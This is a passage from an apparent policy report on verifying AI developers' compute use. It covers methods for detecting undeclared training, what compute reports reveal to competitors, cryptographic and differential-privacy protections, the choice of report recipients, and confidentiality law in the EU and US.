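Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as indicators rather than proof. They did not define the delay at which a regulator should raise an alarm, or measure how often the tests would miss hidden work or wrongly flag an honest developer. They also leave open how a developer might adapt to the tests. The memory test's 350-millisecond gap is large enough that a sensible threshold should be easy to find. The other tasks look less certain, especially the two puzzles, because their solution times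 vary by chance even on an idle chip.

### Combining independent layers

Since each method can fail, Baker and colleagues propose using several that don't depend on one another. Their working paper for the research organisation RAND draws on 18 expert interviews and describes six layers. In principle, each could verify compliance by itself if fully developed. They expose different amounts of the developer's secrets:

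| Layer | What it can expose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The code, models and data on each chip, ideally only to a protected program | Untrusted suppliers and unsolved technical problems |
| Taps on network cables | The data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors, combined with re-running | Physical measurements, plus the data for any work that the regulator re-runs | Small violations fit within the margin of error |
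| Whistleblowers | What employees know, ideally limited to violations and reported in private | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Staff interviews | What employees say under questioning | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Whatever the agencies can obtain, without the developer's consent | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

If three layers each have a 60 per cent chance of detecting a violation and fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4³, or about 6 per cent. The benefit is smaller if they share a weakness. For example, attestation and location checks both rely on the secret key in the chip, so someone who extracts the key could defeat both. The regulator also needs several layers for each of the two tasks, because monitoring known chips doesn't help find a building that isn't on the list.

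A power meter alone exposes relatively little secret information, but it also allows the most computing to be hidden. Reducing the amount that could be hidden requires re-running declared work, which means loading secret data onto a trusted computer.

The trade-off is sharpest for small violations. Baker and colleagues designed their layers for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They think only the security features in chips and the network taps might also work on a smaller scale. Sensors could miss small jobs that fall within their margin of error, and so few people would need to know about these jobs that whistleblowers and interviews would be unreliable. A secret run on 100 chips is therefore hardest to catch without those two layers, which handle the developer's code and data most directly.

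### What nobody has shown at data-centre scale

Kimpson and colleagues planned to test their rhythm detector on many GPUs with an external meter, but did not yet have the equipment. They simulated the power use of training from published measurements, but had to devise their own model of inference. Real inference may also have rhythms that could set off false alarms, for example when a company processes large batches of requests overnight. Batteries that smooth a data centre's power supply could hide the rhythm of training unless the regulator also measured the current between the batteries and the chips.

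The method of comparing electrical current with declared work is at an even earlier stage. Kimpson did not test whether one probe could cover several GPUs, or how the reference would grow for a company that serves many models to customers with changing needs. Each new model or software version might require another supervised recording.

Monfared and colleagues ran their tests on single GPUs. In a training run on 10,000 chips, every chip waits for the slowest one at each step, so a timed task that delays one chip could delay them all. Testing the chips one after another would interrupt the run many times. Testing them all at once would cause fewer interruptions, but the regulator would have to send out and time 10,000 tasks together.

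Baker and colleagues call for pilot projects with AI companies and for teams that try to defeat each method. They expect a determined cheat could probably get around the technical layers until that work has made substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need much less preparation, so a regulator could begin with those.

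## What the report can still give away

A competitor can learn useful things from a report even when it is accurate, complete and properly signed. The hashes hide the model's weights, but the figures reported with them describe the developer's business. A competitor could obtain every report the developer files, through a leak or because a law makes them public, and combine the figures with each other and with public information.

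### Working back from a training total

Start with a single figure, 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for one training run. For a dense model, this is about six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens, so the rival has one equation with two unknowns. A common rule of thumb supplies the second equation. Research on the Chinchilla model in 2022 suggested that a fixed amount of training compute goes furthest with about 20 tokens per weight. If N is the number of weights, then:

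3.5 × 10²⁵ = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

N = √(3.5 × 10²⁵ ÷ 120) ≈ 5.4 × 10¹¹

The rival concludes that the model has about 540 billion weights and that the developer trained it on about 11 trillion tokens. The dense model in the earlier example used the same total training compute, but had 400 billion weights and was trained on 14.4 trillion tokens. For that model, the rival's estimate of the number of weights would be 35 per cent too high, which is fairly close given that the rival used only one reported number and a rule of thumb.

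It works less well on many real models. The first three rows of this table use compute figures from Epoch AI. The last two apply the standard formula to figures from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), both technical reports on open-weight models.

| Model | Training FLOP | Rival's guess | Weights used per token | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 390 billion | 340 billion | 340 billion |
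| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 560 billion | 405 billion | 405 billion |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 420 billion | 120 billion | 120 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 280 billion | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| MiniMax-M2 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 120 billion | 9.8 billion | 230 billion |

The guess for Mistral Large 2 is far too high because developers now train on much more data than the rule suggests. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* explains that developers train smaller models for longer to reduce the compute needed for inference. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that training data per active weight in such models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that by August 2025 recent models were using 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. At that level, 400 tokens per weight, the total of 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would imply 120 billion weights and 48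 trillion tokens.

A rival can't simply switch to the new ratio, because the ratio varies so much between developers. In Epoch AI's data, Llama 3.1-405B had 39 training tokens per weight, while Qwen2.5-32B, released two months later, had 554.

The compute total reveals less about a sparse model than about a dense one. In a mixture of experts, the only weights that affect the total are those that each token passes through. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 33 times as many weights altogether, and a rival can't work out its full size from the compute.

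Reinforcement learning makes a model's size even harder to infer from its total training compute. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that it used more compute on post-training than had gone into pre-training the base model. If half of the 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP went to reinforcement learning, the rule of 20 would give 380 billion weights instead of 540 billion. Listing the two stages separately in a report would remove this uncertainty, but a regulator applying a threshold usually needs only the sum.

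The total reveals more if the rival has another clue. For example, a model's speed and price give some idea of how many weights it uses per token. If the rival estimates 100 billion, it can divide 3.5 × 10²⁵ by 6 × 10¹¹ and conclude that the developer trained on about 58 trillion tokens.

For open-weight models, outsiders can often do the calculation in the other direction, working out the compute from published details of the model. DeepSeek's model card for V4 (2026) gives the number of weights but not the training compute. The technical report adds that V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which is enough to calculate the 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the table. That is 3 per cent below the European threshold, before counting any later training. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found that 29 gave the number of pre-training tokens, but only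 12 gave the compute.

### Harmless figures that combine

The invented report from September lists 7.2 million GPU-hours and 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the rival knows that the chips have a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it can calculate their utilisation:

(1.0 × 10²⁵) ÷ (7.2 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 39 per cent

Utilisation measures how well the developer's engineers keep chips busy, and competitors would like to know it. The developer could hide it by reporting only one of the two figures, but then the regulator couldn't check them against each other.

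The EU's *Model Documentation Form* has a less obvious problem of this kind. It gives different recipients different levels of detail:

| Figure | EU's AI Office | National authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude |
| Number of weights | Two significant figures | A range, such as 100 to 500 billion |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure |
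| Energy used for training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures |
| Compute for a sample inference task | Two significant figures | Two significant figures |

The last row undoes some of the protection in the second. The form suggests generating 100,000 tokens as the sample task. A dense model with 400 billion weights needs about two operations per weight for each token, or 8.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in total. A national official can divide that total by 200,000 to recover the figure of 400 billion weights, although the form gives that official only a range. For a mixture of experts, the same division gives the number of weights used per token.

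The official can then estimate the training total too. The form rounds 14.4 trillion tokens to 1 × 10¹³, and 6 × (4 × 10¹¹ parameters) × (10¹³ tokens) is 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about 30% below the true total of 3.5 × 10²⁵, much closer than an order of magnitude. Anyone designing a reporting form should therefore test what an official could work out by combining the fields.

### Dates and chip counts

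Dates can reveal when a model will launch. If a report shows that a large run began on 1 September 2026, the rival can estimate when it will end. Epoch AI found that training runs for frontier language models have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020, but sees economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months. The run should therefore finish by about the end of May 2027. Later reports would narrow the estimate. If the model's hash appears under training in one month, fine-tuning in the next and inference in the third, a release is probably close. If it never appears under inference, the developer may have abandoned the model.

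Chip counts reveal capacity, although outsiders already know the rough scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing five leading developers used in December 2025, converted into Nvidia H100 chips:

| Developer | Central estimate | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
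| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Competitors would learn little about SpaceXAI from an exact count, but a lot about Google DeepMind. The upper figure for Google DeepMind is two and a half times the lower one because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among the laboratory, cloud customers and other products.

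Competitors care about these numbers. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* (taekim) reports that OpenAI sent its investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". In it, OpenAI compared its 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 with an estimated 1.4 gigawatts for Anthropic, and said it expected Anthropic to reach 7 to 8 gigawatts by the end of 2027. The memo also shows that developers disclose their capacity when it suits them, and part of the objection to a compute report is that someone else would choose the timing.

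Some researchers want developers to publish these figures anyway. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) sets out transparency indicators that credit a developer for disclosing the length of its training run, the type and number of chips, the company that supplied them, and the training compute to one significant figure.

### Research shares

Analysts have already used developers' total spending on research computing to estimate the share that went to final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, took the totals for two Chinese developers from their share-sale documents. MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai spent $216 million, each over a one-year period. Denain and Wu then estimated the cost of the final training runs from the companies' published models, using assumed chip prices and utilisation. They estimated that final runs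 accounted for 22.6 per cent of the spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. Their earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was 9.6 per cent.

Denain and Wu then asked what the difference showed about strategy. A company that learns from its competitors' results should need fewer experiments, so final runs should take up more of its budget. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude models to learn from. Z.ai doesn't fit, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. Much of their uncertainty came from missing compute figures. The estimated cost of MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 alone ranged from $5 million to $51 million, and a compute report would have supplied the missing figure.

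Disclosures every two weeks, as Dean and Larsen suggest, would also reveal changes in how a developer uses its compute. Suppose a developer with 1.19 million H100s, the central estimate for Anthropic, raises the share it uses for research by 5 percentage points for one period. That is 59,500 chips for 336 hours, or 20 million GPU-hours. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips could perform about 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly three times the European threshold. The rival would know that something had started, but couldn't be sure whether it was one large run or thousands of experiments.

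The job log behind the percentages is far more sensitive. Dean and Larsen's sample entries include an internal request to a model called "m6-preview" and a training job on a dataset called "web-mix-v9". From these names alone, a competitor would learn that a new model was running and that the dataset had probably been through several versions.

### Repeated hashes

If two products' entries contain the same model hash, or name the same starting model, a reader can tell that the products are related. Companies sometimes prefer to keep this secret. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. Linked hashes would let any reader of the reports check a claim like this.

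In March 2026, Cursor launched a coding model, Composer 2, without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that users spotted references to Kimi and pressed the company for an explanation. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), the omission drew criticism.

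A regulator has good reason to want to know which base model a model was built on. Cursor said about a quarter of the total compute went into the base model, so a report covering only Cursor's own training would have omitted that quarter. The EU's form asks providers to name any model they started from.

Hashes can also link figures that are harmless on their own. A rival that follows one hash from month to month can see how much inference the model does, which suggests how popular it is. If cloud companies file reports with the same hash, the rival can also see how the developer divides its work among suppliers.

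### Power, memory and counter readings

The most detailed reports would contain readings from the machines, which can reveal a lot about the work being done. In the experiments on catching hidden work, a classifier used a chip's electrical current to tell training from inference almost every time. In simulations, a power meter could follow the rhythm of a large training run. A rival with those readings could tell when the run started, paused or failed, and get some idea of how long each training step took.

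Memory readings can give clues to a model's size. Monfared and colleagues detected a 72-billion-weight model in their memory test because it pushed other data out of the chip's memory. They warn that monitoring must avoid leaking model architectures, training data and application logic. Gloria Z points out that even when a trusted execution environment encrypts its memory, an observer can still see the pattern in which the chip reads and writes it. Nvidia disables its tracing tools in confidential mode, apparently because it considers detailed counters a risk too.

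These measurements identified kinds of work and, at most, hinted at size. They don't show that a regulator's power log would expose the number of layers in a frontier model. But a stored log can't be taken back, and someone may find a better way to analyse it in five years. The safest arrangement is to analyse the readings inside the data centre and send the regulator only the alarms. The regulator could then search old readings for a disguise it has just learned about only if the developer had kept them and the regulator held their hashes.

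### Ranges, delay and fewer reports

A yes-or-no answer about whether training compute exceeded a threshold reveals the least about the model. Even a yes gives some indication of size, since under the rule of 20 a dense model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP would have at least 290 billion weights. But with only these answers, the regulator can't see when a developer is approaching the threshold or judge where the threshold should be. If eight developers all answer yes, it can't tell whether doubling the threshold would exempt one of them or all eight.

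A range gives the regulator a better idea of scale, but readers can still use it to estimate the number of weights. The estimate grows with the square root of the total, so a tenfold range from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP becomes a threefold range from 290 to 910 billion weights. Rounding the total to one significant figure barely changes the estimate. If a developer's running total moves into the next range in October, every reader also knows roughly what the total was that month.

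For the regulator, the main drawback of ranges is that it can't add them up accurately. If each of twelve monthly totals is known only to within a factor of ten, so is the yearly total. The developer can reduce this problem by publishing a cryptographic commitment to the exact figure alongside the range. An auditor could ask to see the figure later, or the developer could give a zero-knowledge proof that it lies in the range. This proof takes very little computation compared with proving that a model produced an answer.

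Delaying disclosure works best for protecting dates. A rival gains little from learning in June that a run began the previous September, especially if the model is already on sale. The developer should publish a commitment to the report at the usual time, so that it can't change the figures before revealing them. But if the regulator also has to wait, it can't intervene in the meantime. In 90 days, the 10,000 chips in the invented report could do 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the European threshold.

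Less frequent reports blur short-term changes. The two-week jump of 5 percentage points in research would add only 0.2 points to a yearly average. But if a cap of 15 per cent also applied to the yearly average, a developer could use 60 per cent of its computing for capabilities research for three months and none for the other nine, and still comply. That may defeat the purpose of the cap if it is meant to prevent a sudden acceleration.

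### A new salt for each report

If the developer used a new salt every month, a rival couldn't follow a model from one report to the next. But the regulator couldn't either, so it couldn't add up the compute from successive stages of training.

One solution is to use a different salt for each recipient and keep each salt the same over time. The regulator could then follow a model through its own reports, while a cloud company and a safety laboratory couldn't match their records with each other's. If the regulator wanted to compare its records with the laboratory's, it would have to ask the developer to reveal the salts or prove that both commitments contained the same hash. This extra step seems acceptable, provided the rules oblige the developer to answer.

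A new salt doesn't help if other fields identify the model. Two entries with the same unusual chip count and neighbouring dates probably describe the same model, even if their hashes differ.

### Adding up totals without showing them

Secure multi-party computation could give a regulator an industry's total compute use without showing it any one firm's figure. Suppose three firms used 20, 30 and 40 units of compute. Each splits its number into three random shares, using arithmetic that starts again at 0 after 999. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other firms.

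| | Share for firm A | Share for firm B | Share for firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A (20) | 612 | 155 | 253 |
| Firm B (30) | 408 | 871 | 751 |
| Firm C (40) | 95 | 330 | 615 |
| Sum of the column | 115 | 356 | 619 |

Each firm adds up the shares it holds and gives the regulator only the sum. The regulator adds 115, 356 and 619 to get 1,090, then drops the thousand to get 90, the correct total. The individual shares look random, so no firm can work out another's figure from the shares it receives.

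The regulator could use such a total to track the industry's growth or check an industry-wide limit. But it couldn't tell which firm had broken a rule, and a firm could distort the total undetected by entering a false number. To prevent false entries, each firm could prove that its shares add up to a figure its chips had signed. More elaborate versions of the method could compute other results, such as how many firms have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP.

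The total also leaks information. Firm A can subtract its own 20 from the total of 90 and learn that the other two used 70 between them. If firm C leaves the group and the others' figures stay the same, the total falls to 50, and everyone learns that C used 40.

### Differential privacy with eight firms

Differential privacy is a way to protect against this kind of subtraction by adding random noise to a published figure. Let D be a set of data and D′ the same set with one participant removed. A publishing method M satisfies the definition if, for every set of possible results S:

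Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. The privacy parameter, ε, controls how strong the protection is. With ε = 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with a participant's data as without it, so a reader can't be very sure what that participant contributed.

The usual method for a total is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. The distribution's scale is the most one participant could change the total, divided by ε. The standard deviation, a measure of the noise's typical size, is √2 times the scale.

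Suppose eight firms report, the largest accounts for 40 per cent of the total, and ε is 1. The scale is then 40 per cent of the total, and the standard deviation is:

√2 × 40% ≈ 57% of the total

The published figure would be of little use to a regulator, because if the true total is 100, there is a 29 per cent chance that the figure will be wrong by more than 50 and a 4 per cent chance that it will be negative.

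The difficulty is that there are too few firms to hide among:

| Who reports | Largest share of the total | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Eight firms, one of them dominant | 40% | 57% |
| The five developers in Epoch AI's estimates | 28% | 40% |
| Eight equal firms | 12.5% | 18% |
| A thousand equal firms | 0.1% | 0.14% |

These figures slightly understate the noise. The noise has to be based on a maximum that everyone agrees on beforehand, because basing it on the actual largest firm would reveal that firm's size. A cautious maximum would be higher and add more noise.

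Repeated reports weaken privacy because readers can average out the noise. The privacy parameters of separate reports add up, so 12 monthly totals with a combined ε of 1 would each need 12 times as much noise as a single report with ε = 1. For the group with the dominant firm, the standard deviation would be almost seven times the monthly total. Choosing ε = 10 for a single report would reduce it to 5.7 per cent of the total, but the guarantee would be very weak, because a result could be up to 22,000 times as likely with a firm's data as without it.

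A noisy figure would also be a poor basis for enforcement, because a developer whose published figure exceeded a limit could blame the noise. Differential privacy makes more sense for statistics about a developer's customers. A developer with a million users could limit how much each one affects the results and publish usage statistics with very little error.

### Choosing a level of detail

Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint could compromise sensitive information and concentrate power among those who run it. Their safeguards include limiting checks to large-scale computing and carefully restricting what sensors and network taps can record. A regulator can similarly limit what is revealed through its choice of report. A national regulator enforcing a training threshold could probably manage with exact totals for each model, and could publish much less than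 it receives. Enforcing a cap on research requires allocation shares and an auditor with access to the log. Only a regulator that expects the developer to run undeclared work on known chips has a strong case for continuous readings.

| Level of reporting | What the regulator can check | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| One yes or no a year | Whether the developer says it crossed a threshold | That it trained at least one very large model |
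| A yearly range, with a commitment to the exact total | Rough scale, and the exact total if an auditor asks for it | Roughly how much computing it used |
| An exact total for each model, with hashes and dates | Thresholds that add up over several stages, and whether the hash matches a tested model | Approximate model size, likely launch dates and which products are related |
| Allocation shares every two weeks | Limits on research, and sudden changes in how the developer uses its chips | Strategy and the probable start of large projects |
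| A log of every job | Whether the developer has labelled its work correctly, and which jobs to re-run | Unreleased models, datasets, experiments and customers |
| Continuous power, memory or counter readings | Whether known chips are doing undeclared work | The timing and kind of work on each machine, and possibly details of the architecture |

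## Who receives the report and what keeps it secret

Many rules require reports to contain more than hashes and a yes-or-no answer, which gives the regulator information it could leak. How well that information is kept secret depends on who receives it and what the law lets them do with it.

### Four possible recipients

| Recipient | What it would see | What it could leak | Whom it might favour | Expertise it needs |
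|---|---|---|---|---|
| National regulator | Totals, hashes and dates from every developer | A comparison of the whole industry | Its own country's companies | Cryptography and AI training |
| Cloud provider | Its customers' chip hours, power use and network traffic | Customers' plans, perhaps to its own AI laboratory | Itself and developers it has invested in | Mostly in place already |
| Private auditor | One developer's job log, and perhaps its staff and code | Details of unreleased models | The developer that pays it or lets it in | AI research and accounting |
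| Joint international body | Evidence from several states' data centres | Military capacity | Its most powerful members | All of the above, from people whom every side accepts |

Reporting straight to a national regulator is the simplest arrangement, and the regulator can compare developers and punish them. But its archive would cover every large developer in the country, so it would be an excellent target for spies. The regulator also needs staff who can tell an honest error from an attempt to cheat, and AI companies can usually pay them more.

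A cloud provider already knows much of what a compute report contains. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes using providers as intermediaries, much as banks check their customers' identities and report suspicious payments. Providers record how many chips each customer rents and for how long, and some also record power use and traffic between servers. Heim and colleagues think these records are probably enough to tell large-scale training from inference and to estimate the compute. The records don't show the customer's training data or architecture. The provider could keep them to itself unless it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, so an honest developer would reveal almost nothing new to anyone.

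This works less well when the provider and the developer have close ties. Google runs its own data centres, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. Both partners profit from fast progress, so Heim and colleagues see unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They suggest more outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and rules to keep providers independent of their customers. Anthropic has warned investors that a provider competing with its customers may also learn too much about them.

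Each provider sees only the work on its own machines, so a developer might hide a training run by splitting it among several. Hiding a run of ten times the threshold would take more than ten providers, and Heim and colleagues doubt that a developer could find enough large ones. Providers could catch smaller splits by comparing records, but exchanging customers' plans with competitors may break competition law. New duties could also burden small providers most and so strengthen the largest ones.

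A private auditor can look much deeper into one company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how staff from the evaluator METR worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on training compute, test results, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, so studying this one company took roughly half a person-year of work.

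Few people can do this kind of work, and they move between companies, governments and research groups. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's AI law, is an example. One of its writers now works for Anthropic, another works for the state office that receives incident reports under that law, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. None of this is improper, but an auditor who has read a developer's job log can't forget it after joining a competitor. A waiting period would help, but it might put off good candidates.

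Rival states would probably not accept each other's regulators, cloud companies or auditors. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Oxford researchers, describes a data centre in a neutral country, guarded by both sides. Software or human assessors would examine secret data there and send out only "compliant" or "not compliant" for each question. Human assessors might then have to stay away from governments and leading AI companies for some years. The researchers also consider isolating them for years, but think this would be unworkable in most cases.

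The joint body could instead leave inspections to national regulators and certify that each country applies the agreed rules, as in civil aviation. The inspected state would probably prefer this, because its most valuable secrets could stay within the country. But the information its rivals received would be less reliable, and it would be worthless if the government helped its own companies cheat.

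A developer could also divide its report among several recipients. For the invented September report, the regulator could receive the model hash and the total, and the cloud provider could confirm the 7.2 million GPU-hours from its bills. An auditor could check the job log on the developer's premises without taking a copy. A leak from any one recipient would expose only part of the information, but the regulator would need the power to combine the parts if they did not match.

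### Confidentiality in European and American law

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code, and to request only data that is strictly necessary. They must also delete the data once they no longer need it. This last duty needs some interpretation for a compute report, because the regulator has to keep hashes and totals for years to follow a model through later training. It could, however, delete supporting documents as soon as it had checked them.

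The article still lets authorities exchange information and issue warnings, and companies must still provide what criminal law requires. The Commission and member states may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under agreements that guarantee adequate secrecy. Under separate EU rules, members of the public can ask for documents that the Commission holds. The Commission can refuse a request in order to protect a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

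California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety documents but lets them redact what they need to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. Incident reports and summaries of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models go to the state instead, and the law exempts both from public records requests. New York's RAISE Act also allows developers to redact trade secrets.

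Neither law requires a monthly compute report. If a state added one, it would have to decide whether to exempt the whole report from public records requests or only some fields. Exempting the whole report would be simpler, but it would also hide whether a developer had crossed a threshold, a fact with little commercial value.

The federal Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request an agency's records, but its fourth exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. Most of a compute report would probably qualify if the agency gave that assurance. A developer would have a weaker case for any figure it had already told investors, such as the split between research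 and customers in Anthropic's securities filing.

The exemption allows an agency to withhold a document but doesn't require it to. A separate law, the Trade Secrets Act, makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. Agencies also normally warn a company before they release its commercial information, so the company can object or go to court.

### When courts, legislators or security agencies ask

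A regulator's duty of secrecy does not protect the developer's own copy of the report. Someone who sues the developer can ask the court to order the company to hand over relevant documents. The judge can allow only the lawyers and their experts to see them, but the information still leaves the company. For example, a publisher in a copyright case might ask for the hashes of the training data and, if they were unsalted, compare them with hashes of its own articles.

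Legislators have stronger rights to information than the public. The Freedom of Information Act does not allow agencies to withhold information from Congress, and a committee can demand documents with a subpoena. The Constitution also protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they reveal in debate. In California, officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security.

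Security agencies can make demands in secret. Heim and colleagues cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges citizens and companies to help with intelligence work when directed. They also report that in 2022 the United States used its foreign intelligence law to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. A foreign developer may therefore expect that anything it reports to a cloud company could reach that company's government.

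Allies have similar disputes. Europe's highest court has struck down two agreements on transferring personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, which would then share some of the information. They also recommend confidential computing, since a provider that can't read its customers' data can't be forced to hand it over.

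If a regulator holds only a commitment to the exact total and a proof that the total is below the threshold, an intelligence agency can't get the figure from the regulator. The agency would have to go to the developer, which would at least know about the demand and might be able to contest it. This gives a foreign developer real protection against the regulator's government, but it does little to protect a developer from its own government.

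### Constitutional limits in the United States

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. *Compute Monitoring*, by a Stanford law student, examines how that ban would apply to a rule requiring cloud providers to report on their customers. No court has decided such a case, so the article draws on decisions about telephones, email and images of child abuse.

It concludes that usage metrics have little protection. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that people have no right to privacy in the numbers they dial, because callers give those numbers to the telephone company, which records them for its own business. The amount of compute a customer buys and the hours it runs are similar, since the provider needs both for billing.

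A customer who encrypts a training dataset and keeps the key has a stronger claim to privacy, having deliberately prevented the provider from reading the data. Courts have treated passwords and encryption as signs that people expect privacy, and more recent Supreme Court decisions on mobile phones have also given weight to how much digital records can reveal. The question is still open, and the legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption alone does not create a right to privacy.

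A law that required cloud companies to search their customers' files for dangerous training runs could make the companies agents of the government, and the Fourth Amendment would then limit their searches. By contrast, several appeals courts have held that a company is not acting for the government when it chooses to scan for child abuse images, even though it must report any it finds.

Power readings are harder to classify because they are usage metrics that can also reveal what a chip is doing, as the experiments on detecting hidden work showed. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police had carried out a search when they used a thermal camera to measure the heat of a house from outside. The Court relied mainly on the special protection of the home, so the decision may not help the owner of a data centre.

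Under the First Amendment, courts are more lenient about compulsory commercial disclosures if they are purely factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome. According to *Compute Monitoring*, a statement of when a training run took place and how much compute it used would probably pass this test, but a provider's opinion on whether a model could help hackers might not. The US Department of Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024 that would have required such judgements about foreign customers' models.

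Most entries in the invented report are facts of the first kind. The FLOP figure is an estimate, but a clear counting rule would leave little room for opinion. A requirement that chips sign the report could be more open to challenge if developers had to buy new hardware to comply, because they could argue that the burden was excessive.

A rule forcing cloud companies to build a way around their own encryption would probably fail, according to the article. Courts have treated some computer code as speech, and these companies have publicly promised to protect their customers' data. In a similar dispute in 2016, the FBI wanted Apple to write software to unlock a gunman's iPhone, but got into the phone by other means before the courts settled the matter. A back door into everyone's cloud data would be much broader, and a determined customer could avoid it by adding a second layer of encryption.

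These limits push regulators towards totals and away from details of the model, which suits a confidential report.

### When secrecy protects the developer

Confidentiality can also keep the public from finding out that a developer has broken a rule or played down a risk. METR's work at Anthropic shows how this can happen even when an outsider has unusually good access.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible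 interpretations, so other experts might have reached a different conclusion from it.

METR was allowed to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement.

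Anthropic's private risk report was also worded differently from the public one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

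An earlier disagreement came in May, when METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same kind of risk, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the private evidence that METR considered, including five passages missing from the public version, an internal review and some monitoring results. An outside reader with access to such material can be useful, but a developer that grants access voluntarily can refuse it next time.

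According to the Carnegie report, SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks that can inform later laws. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues regard the law as a first step, and want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. If developers redact the most informative evidence and no official sees it, California will have little evidence to inform later laws.

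A compute report could avoid some of these problems because it has fixed fields. The law could forbid developers to redact the model hash, the period covered and whether training crossed a threshold. The regulator would always receive the complete report, even if the public version was redacted. The developer could also publish a salted hash of each redacted passage. SB 53 requires developers to keep the full text for five years, but a hash would let a court confirm later that nobody had changed it.

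### Penalties, whistleblowers and audits

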